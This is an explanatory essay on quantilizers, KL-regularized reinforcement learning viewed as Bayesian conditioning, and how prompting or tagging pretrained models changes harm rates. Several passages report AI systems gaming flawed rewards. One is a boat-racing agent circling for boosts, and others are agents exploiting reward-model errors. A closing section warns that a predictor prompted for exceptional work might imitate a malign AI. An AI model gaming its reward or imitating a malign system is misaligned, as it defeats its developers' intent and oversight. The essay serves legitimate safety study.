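# Prompted, conditioned and feedback-tagged pretrained models as low-harm base distributions

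## What is a base distribution, and why should its harm be low?

A base distribution is the set of probabilities from which a soft optimizer starts. An ordinary optimizer searches for whichever output scores highest on some measure of quality. A soft optimizer also searches, but it either samples its outputs from the base distribution or is penalized for moving away from it. It stays close because measures of quality tend to be wrong somewhere, and a hard search tends to find the errors. Staying near a distribution of ordinary, mostly harmless behaviour limits the damage, but it also makes the optimizer only about as safe as that distribution. With language models, developers can choose which distribution to use.

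### Language models as distributions

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and spreads a little over thousands of alternatives. To write a reply, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of the whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. So a model and a prompt define a distribution over every reply the model could produce, and an optimizer can use it as its base distribution.

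Developers train a raw pretrained model only by running it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure doesn't distinguish good text from bad. The model learns to continue a text in the same vein, whether it is a physics lecture or a racist rant. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

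The usual choice of base distribution is a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, which is a copy of the pretrained model's parameters saved after further training on demonstrations but before any reinforcement learning. Demonstrations are prompts paired with the kind of answer the developers want, written by people or by another model. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a much narrower range of text, and afterward it mostly answers questions when it gets them.

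### The quantilizer and its guarantee

The quantilizer is the soft optimizer with the simplest proof. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). She was worried about maximizers whose utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, leaves out something people care about. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Milder versions have already happened. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes a learning agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same boost because that scored more than finishing the race.

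A quantilizer needs a base distribution P, a utility function U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks all outputs by U, best first, then goes down the ranking, adding up the probability that P gives to each output, until the total reaches q. It then samples from that top slice in proportion to P. (An output that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its probability that fits.) With q = 0.1, the result is a random draw from the best tenth of what the base would produce. With q = 1, it is a draw from the base itself. As q shrinks towards 0, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over whatever the base can produce.

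The guarantee takes two steps. The probabilities inside the slice add up to q, so dividing each of them by q makes them add up to 1. Hence no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every output x. Now let c(x) be the cost of an output, meaning whatever harm the utility function missed, and assume that it is never negative. Then

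E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (P(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q)·E_P[c].

The expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. This bound is appealing because it holds even if nobody knows the cost function c.

Suppose a model produces something harmful once in 100,000 replies, and a quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 uses it as the base distribution. The quantilizer's harm rate is then at most 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1%. It reaches 1% only if the utility function ranks every harmful reply in the top thousandth. If the utility function ranks harmful replies near the bottom, the harm rate is lower than the base model's.

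But the bound is relative to the base rate of harm. If that rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 and q stays the same, the bound rises from 1% to 100%, so the quantilizer could do harm every time without breaking the guarantee. MIRI concedes that the method "depends strongly" on how designers specify the base distribution, and adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Even at 1% per draw, a hundred independent draws give a 63% chance of at least one harmful result.

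The guarantee also assumes that hidden effects are never good. If they can be, a base distribution's average harm might look low only because rare hidden benefits cancel common hidden harms, and a quantilizer could lose the benefits and keep the harms. Carey extends Taylor's theorem to this case. The guarantee weakens by b·(1−q)/q when hidden benefits are at most b, and it vanishes when both benefits and harms are unbounded. This is less of a worry for language models if harm means the probability of a harmful reply, since a probability cannot be negative.

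Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* (2019) recaps Taylor's argument that no other rule can give a better guarantee than quantilizing, at least under her assumptions. Suppose the most a strategy multiplies any output's probability by is t. All the hidden harm might come from that one output, so the strategy's expected harm can only be guaranteed to be at most t times the base distribution's. Given a cap on t, the highest-utility strategy is to multiply the probabilities of the top-ranked outputs by t and drop everything else, which is quantilizing. A rule that always returns one fixed "best" output has a very weak guarantee, even if it counts likelihood in an output's favour, because any particular long text has a minute probability under the base distribution, and returning it every time multiplies that probability by an enormous factor.

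Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using human play as the base distribution. Reinforcement learning agents gamed the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the true score each time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of the human play on a hopping-robot task. On a car task and video pinball, imitation was already enough to beat the reinforcement learning agents, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments used small networks with five runs each, so they provide little direct evidence about language models.

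*Quantilization*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's glossary, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. But a rough version is easy to build with a language model, by drawing 1,000 replies, scoring them all and keeping the best. Each draw produces a given reply only with that reply's probability under the base distribution, so again no reply becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was there.

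### KL divergence and the penalty in reinforcement learning

Developers of language models more often use reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score based on how far the model has moved from the base distribution, which is called the reference model in this setting. The penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting towards replies that score well only because of flaws in the reward function.

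The usual measure of distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. Draw an output from the new distribution, ask how many times more probable it is there than under the old one, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same and infinite if the new one produces something that the old one never would. Writing π for the model in training, r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, KL-regularized reinforcement learning looks for the π that maximizes

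E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ P), where KL(π ‖ P) = Σ π(x)·log(π(x)/P(x)).

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, so the reward dominates only when β is small. The best π is a reweighted copy of P, which is why the method can be interpreted as Bayesian conditioning.

Quantilizing can be measured on the same scale. When the slice ends cleanly between two outputs, every output in it becomes exactly 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence from the base is log(1/q), or about 6.9 for q = 1/1,000 with natural logarithms. But a small KL divergence does not cap the change in any single output, because it is an average. Raising a harmful reply's probability from one in a million to 1%, while scaling everything else down evenly, makes that reply 10,000 times as likely but gives a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could multiply the probability of harm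 by at most about 1.09. So a small penalty term at the end of training is weaker evidence of safety than the quantilizer's bound, although both methods start from P and inherit its faults.

### Base harm and coverage

Base harm is the probability of harmful outputs under the base distribution, or their expected severity if some harms are worse than others. It depends on the prompts. For example, a model can have almost no base harm on cooking questions but a lot on requests for abuse. Many experiments therefore measure an attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that the model completes or complies with. This rate is useful for comparing models, but it is very different from the figure in the worked case above. A tester needs about 300,000 samples, all harmless, to be 95% confident that a harm rate is below one in 100,000.

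Coverage is the probability the base distribution assigns to the good outputs an optimizer needs to find. A model that refuses everything has a base harm of zero, but no optimizer can get anything useful out of it.

A toy case shows how the two interact. Someone has mixed two cleaning products in the bathroom and asks what to do about the sharp smell. Suppose only four replies are possible: an excellent one that advises leaving and letting air in and names the gas that may have formed, a vague one, a refusal, and a dangerous one that recommends pouring in a third product. Suppose also that the utility function gives too much weight to confident detail, so it ranks the dangerous reply first and the excellent one second. Here are three base distributions, each with q equal to the probability of the excellent reply.

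| | Base A | Base B | Base C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent reply | 2% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Vague reply | 87.9% | 19.98% | 87.99% |
| Refusal | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Dangerous reply | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Factor 1/q | 50 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Dangerous replies after quantilizing | 5% | 100% | 0.5% |

Base B has a tenth of A's harm, so it is the better choice for sampling alone, but after quantilizing it is by far the worst of the three. B makes the dangerous reply ten times less likely than A does, and the excellent reply two hundred times less likely. The optimizer therefore has to optimize much harder to find anything good, and the dangerous reply fills the entire slice. Changing q does not fix this, because the excellent reply can never make up more than half of the draws. Base C has the same low harm as B without the loss of coverage, and it does ten times better than A.

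If q equals coverage, the quantilizer's harm rate is at most the base distribution's harm rate divided by coverage. This is a crude summary, since real replies don't fall neatly into four categories and "good enough" is a matter of degree. But it is a reason to distrust any comparison of base distributions that reports only harm.

How much coverage an optimizer needs depends on the task. In 2023, Alex Altair asked on the Alignment Forum about also discarding the very top of the ranking, where the strangest outputs are (*Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*). One commenter agreed that this works for stacking blocks, if the disasters are at the 99.99th percentile and the 99th is good enough. The commenter said it does not work for a task like curing cancer, because the designer wants the system to do something unlikely and so cannot also restrict it to likely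 things.

Coverage is a property of a model's outputs, not its knowledge. A model may know which cleaning products give off chlorine when mixed, and be able to recognize a dangerous recipe, yet give almost no probability to writing one. The excellent reply in the toy case depends on that knowledge. Making a model ignorant of a harm is a different intervention from making it unlikely to produce the harm, and ignorance can reduce coverage of good answers on the same subject.

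### Three candidates

To make the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, someone has to write or collect demonstrations and then pay for another round of training. The checkpoint's harm and coverage both depend on what the demonstrations contain. If they include many refusals and few excellent answers, the checkpoint may look like Base B.

A prompt can condition a raw pretrained model without further training. Conditioning means restricting or reweighting a distribution by evidence. Here the evidence is the text before the reply, such as an introduction that presents what follows as a conversation with a careful expert, and the model gives more probability to whatever tends to follow such text. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) calls sampling from a suitably conditioned model a natural way to build a quantilizer. A control token can serve the same purpose as a prompt. It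 is a special token that the model has learned to associate with some property of the surrounding text, so it is available only if the training text contained it.

Conditional training deliberately adds such tokens to the pretraining data. A classifier or reward model scores each segment of text, and developers put a feedback tag in front of the segment according to its score, one tag for good text and another for bad. They then train on everything by ordinary next-token prediction, and sample with the good tag in place. The bad text stays in the training data, so the model can still learn from it. However, developers must choose a scorer before pretraining starts. If they later want a tag for a harm they had not thought of, they have to train the model again on newly tagged text.

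## In what sense is KL-regularized reinforcement learning Bayesian conditioning?

Bayesian conditioning uses evidence to turn one distribution, the prior, into another, the posterior. KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the same structure. The base distribution is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the best possible policy (the model's distribution over outputs after training) is the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) made this argument for language models. This structure matters when choosing a base distribution because it makes some changes to the base interchangeable with changes to the reward.

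### Why plain reward maximization collapses

Without the KL penalty, training maximizes only expected reward, E_π[r(x)]. The best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, or splits it among replies tied for the top score, because any probability on a lower-scoring reply reduces the average. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which models trained for reward became less fluent, less varied or more repetitive.

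Collapse would occur even with a perfect reward, because the optimal policy would still write only the best reply. Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the best output. But they point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ties are very common, and plain reward maximization doesn't determine how the policy divides its probability among correct replies. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse an ideal training step that raises expected reward while staying close to the current model. They prove that this step multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded replies by the same factor, so correct replies keep their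 relative probabilities. With this kind of reward, the objective therefore doesn't force the model to concentrate on one correct answer, though noise in real training can still cause it to.

### The optimum with the KL penalty

Korbak and colleagues write π₀ for the base distribution P. With the penalty restored, the objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

and the policy that maximizes it is

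π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

This is an exponential tilt of the base distribution. It multiplies each reply's probability by exp(r(x)/β), then divides by Z so the probabilities sum to 1.

To prove it, take logarithms of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

r(x) = β·log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β·log Z.

Now put this into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

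J(π) = β·Σ π(x)·[log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x))] + β·log Z
= β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest only when π = π*. The proof needs a positive β and a finite Z, and Z is finite if the reward has an upper limit. Fan (2026) derives the same formula using calculus in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

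The KL divergence at the end of the proof measures how far the policy is from π*, not from π₀. Multiplied by β, it equals the gap between the policy's score and the best possible score.

We can apply the formula to the earlier case of the mixed cleaning products, using Base A, β = 1 and a reward that ranks the four replies sensibly.

| Reply | Base probability | Reward | Factor exp(r) | Probability under π* |
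|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2% | 3 | 20.1 | 13.9% |
| Vague | 87.9% | 1 | 2.7 | 82.6% |
| Refusal | 10% | 0 | 1 | 3.5% |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | −3 | 0.05 | 0.002% |

The vague reply is still much more likely than the excellent one, although its reward is much lower. It started out 44 times as likely, and the rewards shift the odds towards the excellent reply by a factor of only 7.4.

The formula also implies that two replies with the same reward keep the ratio they had under the base, so harm that the reward model doesn't detect depends on the base distribution. For example, if the reward model gives the same reward to a correct dose of a medicine and a dangerous one, and the base writes the dangerous dose once for every fifty correct ones, then so does the optimal policy.

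### Prior, evidence and posterior

Let G be an event such as "this text is good". Bayes' rule gives the probability of a text x once we know that G is true:

p(x|G) = p(x)·p(G|x) / P(G).

The exponential tilt has the same form. The prior p(x) is π₀(x), the factor exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood p(G|x), and Z takes the place of P(G).

Korbak and colleagues make the match exact with a technique from control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) introduces a binary "optimality" variable O and defines p(O=1|x) = exp(r(x)). Conditioning on O = 1 then gives π₀(x)·exp(r(x))/Z, which is the tilt with β = 1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the definition requires that rewards never be positive. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every score meets this requirement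 without changing the posterior, because the constant cancels in Z. Levine also describes a temperature that serves the same purpose as β. He presents the article as a tutorial on an established idea and credits earlier work by Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen and Toussaint.

The conditioning is literal when r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base is inoffensive, and π* is the distribution of the base's texts given that they are inoffensive.

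With β = 1, the proof also shows that log Z is at least E_π[r(x)] − KL(π ‖ π₀) for every policy π. Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound. In variational inference, they maximize it to approximate a posterior that is too complicated to compute directly. KL-regularized reinforcement learning maximizes the same quantity, so Korbak and colleagues classify it as variational inference. On their account, the penalty brings the prior into the calculation, and without it there would be no posterior to approximate.

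### Forbidding outputs outright

Some requirements are all or nothing. Suppose a dialogue system must never curse. Let b(x) be 1 if x contains no curse word and 0 if it contains one. The target is

π*(x) = π₀(x)·b(x) / Z,

where Z is the probability that the base writes a reply without a curse. Replies with curses drop to zero, and dividing by Z scales up all the others equally. If 5% of the base's replies contain a curse, each clean reply becomes about 1.05 times as likely as before. (The paper's text defines b the wrong way round, with 1 for a curse, and Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, repeats the slip. The surrounding sentences make the intended meaning clear.)

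To get this result from reinforcement learning, the reward would have to be zero for allowed replies and minus infinity for forbidden ones. *GIST* (2026) notes that with an ordinary 0-or-1 reward, a wrong answer still keeps e^(−1/β) times the weight of a right one. This factor is 37% at β = 1 and about one part in 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Quantilizing is also a case of all-or-nothing conditioning. If b(x) is 1 for replies in the top fraction q and 0 for the rest, then Z = q and π* is the quantilizer's distribution.

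Developers can sample from such a target without training by drawing replies from the base and discarding those that fail the test. This takes 1/Z draws on average, which is about 1.05 when 95% of replies pass and 10,000 when one in 10,000 does.

### Changing the base or changing the reward

Now suppose developers condition the base on G first and then run reinforcement learning with the conditioned model as the reference. The new reference is

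π_G(x) = π₀(x)·p(G|x) / P(G).

Taking logarithms and averaging over π gives

KL(π ‖ π_G) = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[log p(G|x)] + log P(G).

The objective with the new reference is therefore

E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_G) = E_π[r(x) + β·log p(G|x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) − β·log P(G).

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Penalizing KL divergence from π_G is therefore equivalent to penalizing divergence from π₀ and adding β·log p(G|x) to the reward. In both cases, the optimal policy is proportional to π₀(x)·p(G|x)·exp(r(x)/β). The added reward is zero for a reply that is certain to be good and about −4.6β for a reply with a 1% chance of being good. A reply with no chance of being good gets zero probability under either formulation.

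Levine notes an early form of this identity, that any non-uniform prior over actions can be absorbed into the reward. Other papers have used the identity in reverse. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that moves the optimum to a chosen target. The reward is positive wherever the reference gives an output less probability than the target does, and negative wherever it gives more. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the probabilities of a model already trained with reinforcement learning with those of its reference to recover the reward, up to a positive scale and a constant for each prompt.

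So prompting, tagging and reward training can all be used to approximate the same target distribution. In reward training, developers set r(x) = β·log p(G|x) and leave the base distribution unchanged. In conditional training, a perfect next-token predictor sampled with the good tag would produce exactly the training distribution conditioned on that tag, and p(G|x) would be the probability that the scorer tags x as good. In prompting, the evidence is the text of the prompt. Developers don't choose p(prompt|x) directly, because it depends on which kinds of text followed such prompts in the training data.

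Supervised fine-tuning fits the Bayesian account less well. Huang and colleagues explain that it pulls the model towards the distribution of the demonstrations. That distribution need not resemble the base model's own good outputs. But Fan shows that fine-tuning again targets π* if the demonstrations are samples from the base model and developers weight each one by exp(r(x)/β).

Some training methods published in 2026 depend on this equivalence. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses a form of context distillation, in which a model without a demonstration in its prompt is trained to imitate a copy of itself that has one. The paper shows that this amounts to reinforcement learning with an implicit reward, the log-probability of a reply with the demonstration minus its log-probability without it. It also assumes that the model with the demonstration is close to the optimal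 next policy, which it calls the "In-Context Assumption". *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) proposes testing this assumption by checking whether imitation changes the parameters in the same direction as ordinary reward training.

The identity holds only if the added reward term has weight β. Conditioning the base on G counts the evidence for G once, whatever β is. If developers instead add log p(G|x) to the reward with a fixed weight w, the evidence counts w/β times, so changing β later would also change how strongly the policy avoids harm.

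### When the reward is not a likelihood

The formula for π* holds for any reward with a finite Z, but the reward is sometimes not evidence in the ordinary sense. A typical reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of texts. The difference between two scores predicts which text a person would prefer, but neither score is the log probability that a text is good. The exponentiated score still acts as a likelihood in the formula, but the event O is then true by definition rather than observed, and nobody can check the probabilities by counting how often it happens. Fan therefore calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a generalized Bayes update.

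β is another departure from ordinary Bayesian reasoning, where the likelihood itself settles how much the evidence counts. Here exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, so β = 1/2 counts the evidence twice, as if two independent witnesses had given the same report. In the cleaning-products table, moving from β = 1 to β = 1/2 raises the excellent reply from 13.9% to 55%. Nothing in the theory shows that either figure is the right one.

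Counting evidence twice is risky when the evidence is unreliable. Korbak and colleagues cite two human-feedback studies in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. They also warn that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and that language models can learn to exploit its errors. If the reward is faulty, the posterior is based on the wrong evidence even when the conditioning is done correctly.

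### Choosing the target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues divide the work into modelling, which means choosing the target distribution, and inference, which means getting samples from it. Either can fail without the other, so even a perfect inference algorithm can reproduce a badly chosen target. Training and rejection sampling can both do inference for the same target, but training has an extra difficulty because there may be no setting of the network's parameters that represents the target exactly.

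They also argue that minimizing divergence from a target distribution explains the method's success better than maximizing reward does. Reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, while generative distributional control, which minimizes the KL divergence in the opposite direction and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This is a fair point about the form of the objective, but the target still depends on the reward. If the reward is constant, π* equals π₀ and training gains nothing.

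A constant reward also tests how closely training follows the theory, because it carries no evidence and conditioning on it should leave the model unchanged. Huang and colleagues study a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every reply. The average parameter update is zero, but they prove, under a concavity condition, that the model's outputs become less varied on average because random errors in each step accumulate. A penalty tying the model to a fixed reference would counteract this drift, but their setting has none. They argue that similar noise contributes to the loss of variety in ordinary reinforcement learning.

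A policy learns from the replies it samples. If the excellent reply has a probability of 0.01% under the starting policy, a training run that samples 1,000 replies to a prompt has only about a 10% chance of sampling it even once, however much probability π* gives it. Two reference models can therefore be very different starting points, even when the identity guarantees that they have the same target. Training that starts from π_G benefits from the conditioning from the first step, whereas training that starts from π₀ has to find the good replies and learn to avoid the bad ones through the added reward.

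Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary and say it gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also say it doesn't explain a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that expected reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model throughout training. The exponential tilt does produce this pattern in the simple case where rewards under the base are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The optimal policy's expected reward then exceeds the base's by σ²/β and its KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this relationship holds across the optimal policies for different values of β, and a model partway through training need not match any of them.

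### Conditioning an agent without training it

Since π* is a posterior, developers can in principle sample from it without changing the model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents built on commercial models, whose parameters outsiders can't access. The prior is the distribution over whole runs of the agent, including its actions and the environment's responses. The posterior multiplies each run's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the run's total reward.

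The method starts fifteen runs of the same task. At chosen steps, a smaller model trained on earlier runs predicts how much reward each run will earn. The algorithm then resamples the runs, which tends to drop those with low predicted reward and duplicate those with high predicted reward, and the resulting runs continue. At the end it keeps the run with the highest reward. The researchers compared this with a single run and with the best of fifteen independent runs on simulated online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting (TextCraft).

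| Task and agent's model | Single run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In most of these rows, most of the gain comes from making fifteen attempts instead of one, and resampling adds less. Resampling made GPT-5.1 worse on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 already did so well there that the smaller model had little variety to learn from and discarded promising runs.

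They also compared Agentic Monte Carlo with GRPO, a common form of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, on SciWorld. Starting from the same 3-billion-parameter model, Agentic Monte Carlo scored higher than GRPO once it used 25 runs per task. This supports the idea that sampling can substitute for training, although the GRPO scores came from another team's paper, and the sampling method needs its extra runs every time someone uses it. The scores don't show how closely the samples match the posterior. The match becomes exact only as the number of runs grows without limit, and keeping the highest-reward run adds a further optimization step.

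Agents raise a further problem because a website or tool may respond unpredictably, whereas the result of adding a token to a text is certain. Levine warns that conditioning on success then also conditions on good luck, so an agent that acts on the result can take extreme risks as if it controlled the outcome. Agentic Monte Carlo includes the environment's responses in its prior, so it too favours lucky runs. That does little damage in a simulation, where the user gets the run that worked and the others are discarded. With real purchases or files, the discarded runs would also have taken effect, causing harm at the base model's rate.

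## How far can conditioning lower harm, and when does it raise it?

If developers condition a base distribution P perfectly on a label G, such as "not toxic", the new harm rate depends only on the old one and on how often harmful and benign outputs get the label. Conditioning can remove most of the harm that the label detects without raising other harms much if most outputs get the label, but it can make a rare harm common if hardly any do.

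### A cap on every output

Let g(x) be the probability that output x gets the label. With a hard label, g(x) is always 0 or 1, and with a soft label it can be anything in between. P(G) is the average of g(x) over the base distribution, or the share of the base's outputs that pass. Writing P_G for the conditioned distribution, Bayes' rule gives

P_G(x) = P(x)·g(x)/P(G) ≤ P(x)/P(G),

because g(x) is at most 1. Conditioning therefore multiplies no output's probability by more than 1/P(G). Summing over all harmful outputs gives the same cap on harm as a whole, P_G(harm) ≤ P(harm)/P(G), even for harms that nobody has thought of. The quantilizer's 1/q bound is the case where G means "in the top fraction q".

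*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies the same reasoning to copying. It compares a model with a "safe" model that never saw a given copyrighted work. If no output is more than 2^k times as likely under the model as under the safe model, the model is at most 2^k times as likely to copy that work. One of the paper's algorithms enforces this limit by discarding outputs that exceed it. If a share ν of samples survives, the discarding raises the limit by a factor of 1/ν.

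A hard label makes every accepted output exactly 1/P(G) times as likely, so the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is log(1/P(G)). Kozma and Samotij (2021) give this proof in *Lower tails via relative entropy*, a study of rare events in random graphs. For a soft label, log(1/P(G)) is only an upper limit. For example, a label that passes half of all outputs at random has P(G) = 0.5, but conditioning on it leaves the distribution unchanged.

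Hard conditioning is also the smallest change that satisfies the condition. For any distribution α that produces only accepted outputs,

KL(α ‖ P) = KL(α ‖ P_G) + log(1/P(G)),

and the first term on the right is zero only when α = P_G. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a database paper about scanned text, relies on this fact to justify keeping the relative probabilities of the strings it selects.

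### A label that makes mistakes

Now take some invented figures. Suppose 1% of the base's outputs are harmful, and the label passes 10% of the harmful outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the benign ones. Then

P(G) = 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9415, and
P_G(harm) = 0.001 / 0.9415 ≈ 0.106%.

Conditioning lowers harm by a factor of about nine. If the label is hard, the KL divergence from the base is only 0.06. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, conditioning lowers the bound on harm from 100% (100 × 1%), which guarantees nothing, to about 10.6%.

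Harm depends much more on the share of harmful outputs that pass than on false rejections. Halving that share would lower harm from 0.106% to 0.053%, while eliminating false rejections would lower it only to 0.101%. A second label with the same error rates would lower harm to 0.011% if its mistakes were independent of the first label's, but it would remove no further harm if both labels passed the same harmful outputs.

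The label also helps proportionally less on prompts where the base model is more often harmful. Conditioning multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 0.10/0.95. If a user asks for abuse and the base complies 90% of the time, the same label lowers harm only to 49%. The share of outputs that pass drops to 18.5%, so the cap on other harms rises from 1.06 to 5.4.

Vyas and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which the user pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. Even the safe model would comply, so a model can copy the text every time and stay within the cap. They consider this reasonable, comparing it to pasting text into a word processor. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) criticizes the definition, proving that a model can meet it and still enable verbatim copying. For base distributions, this means that a cap on a ratio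 offers little protection when the base's own harm rate is high.

### Harm that the label does not measure

For any cost c(x), the change in expected cost is

E[c|G] − E[c] = Cov(c, g) / P(G).

The covariance is positive if more harmful outputs tend to get the label more often than others, and negative if they tend to get it less often. Because the covariance is divided by P(G), its effect is larger when the label is rare. If a harm is uncorrelated with the label, the covariance is zero and conditioning doesn't change that harm. Conditioning can also raise a harm that the label misses. A toxicity label, for example, may pass every politely worded medical error. If such errors made up 0.2% of the base's outputs, they would make up 0.212% after conditioning on the label in the worked example.

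Conditioning is safer if the label is exactly what developers care about. Replacing c with g in the formula gives an improvement of Var(g)/P(G), which is never negative. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a more general result for agents that take many steps. An agent that exactly imitates the actions from its own successful runs can't have a lower success rate than before, but it may hardly improve. In Russo's example, an agent chooses equally often between two options with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, and conditioning on success raises its overall rate from 50% to 50.005%.

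This guarantee doesn't cover proxies. Russo shows that the gain from conditioning on a proxy depends on how sharply the proxy distinguishes between actions and how well it correlates with the true goal. Conditioning on a sharper proxy can therefore improve the agent more than conditioning on the true goal, but conditioning on a badly correlated one makes the agent worse.

### Common and rare conditions

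Most text satisfies the condition "not toxic", but far less satisfies "written by an exceptional expert". If one output in a thousand does, conditioning on it can multiply the probability of a harm by at most 1,000, so it could raise an unnoticed harm from one in 100,000 to 1%. Conditioning on a hard label this rare gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model, the same as quantilizing with q = 1/1,000. Asking for exceptional text is therefore already strong optimization, even without a reward function.

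The table keeps the base harm at 1% and compares the toxicity label with two versions of the expert label.

| Condition | Harmful outputs that pass | Benign outputs that pass | P(G) | Harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 10% | 95% | 94.15% | 0.106% |
| Exceptional expert, judged well | 0.01% | 0.101% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Exceptional expert, judged badly | 5% | 0.051% | 0.1% | 50% |

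The badly judged expert label rejects 95% of harmful outputs, more than the toxicity label does, but it raises harm from 1% to 50% because it also rejects 99.95% of benign outputs. This could happen if the scorer gave high scores to confident writing, whether or not it was expert, and so passed a lot of fluent quackery. A low pass rate for harmful outputs is therefore not evidence of safety on its own. Rare conditions don't always raise harm, as the well-judged label shows, but they make it much easier for the scorer's mistakes to make up most of what passes.

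*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of how conditioning on a rare outcome can backfire. It studies agents that learn which actions preceded each level of reward, then take the actions that preceded a high one. In one example, a safe action always pays slightly less than 1, while a gamble occasionally pays 1 and otherwise pays nothing. Suppose the safe action pays 0.99 and the gamble wins 1% of the time. An agent conditioned on a reward of 1 always gambles, because only the gamble ever produced that reward, and it earns 0.01 on average.

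Russo finds a similar reversal in a simulated choice among 100 options. One option reliably pays about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Conditioning on a moderately high payoff favours the reliable option, but conditioning on too high a payoff favours the volatile ones, and the average payoff falls below that of choosing at random. Generating text involves no such random payoff, but a noisy scorer could have the same effect, because a very high threshold would favour the kinds of text it scores most erratically.

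Conditioning on high quality can select the wrong author even when quality is judged correctly. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper on using language models as predictors, warns that extremely capable work might be most likely to come from an advanced AI system, possibly a malign one, so a good predictor prompted for such work would imitate that system. The paper describes a model that wrote an article about the future of AI and then credited it to an AI author. It suggests that the model's own text may have looked machine-written, but allows that the wording of the byline could have been responsible. One anecdote is weak evidence, but there is also a statistical reason for the worry, since the rarer the kind of text a prompt asks for, the more an unusual source can dominate it.

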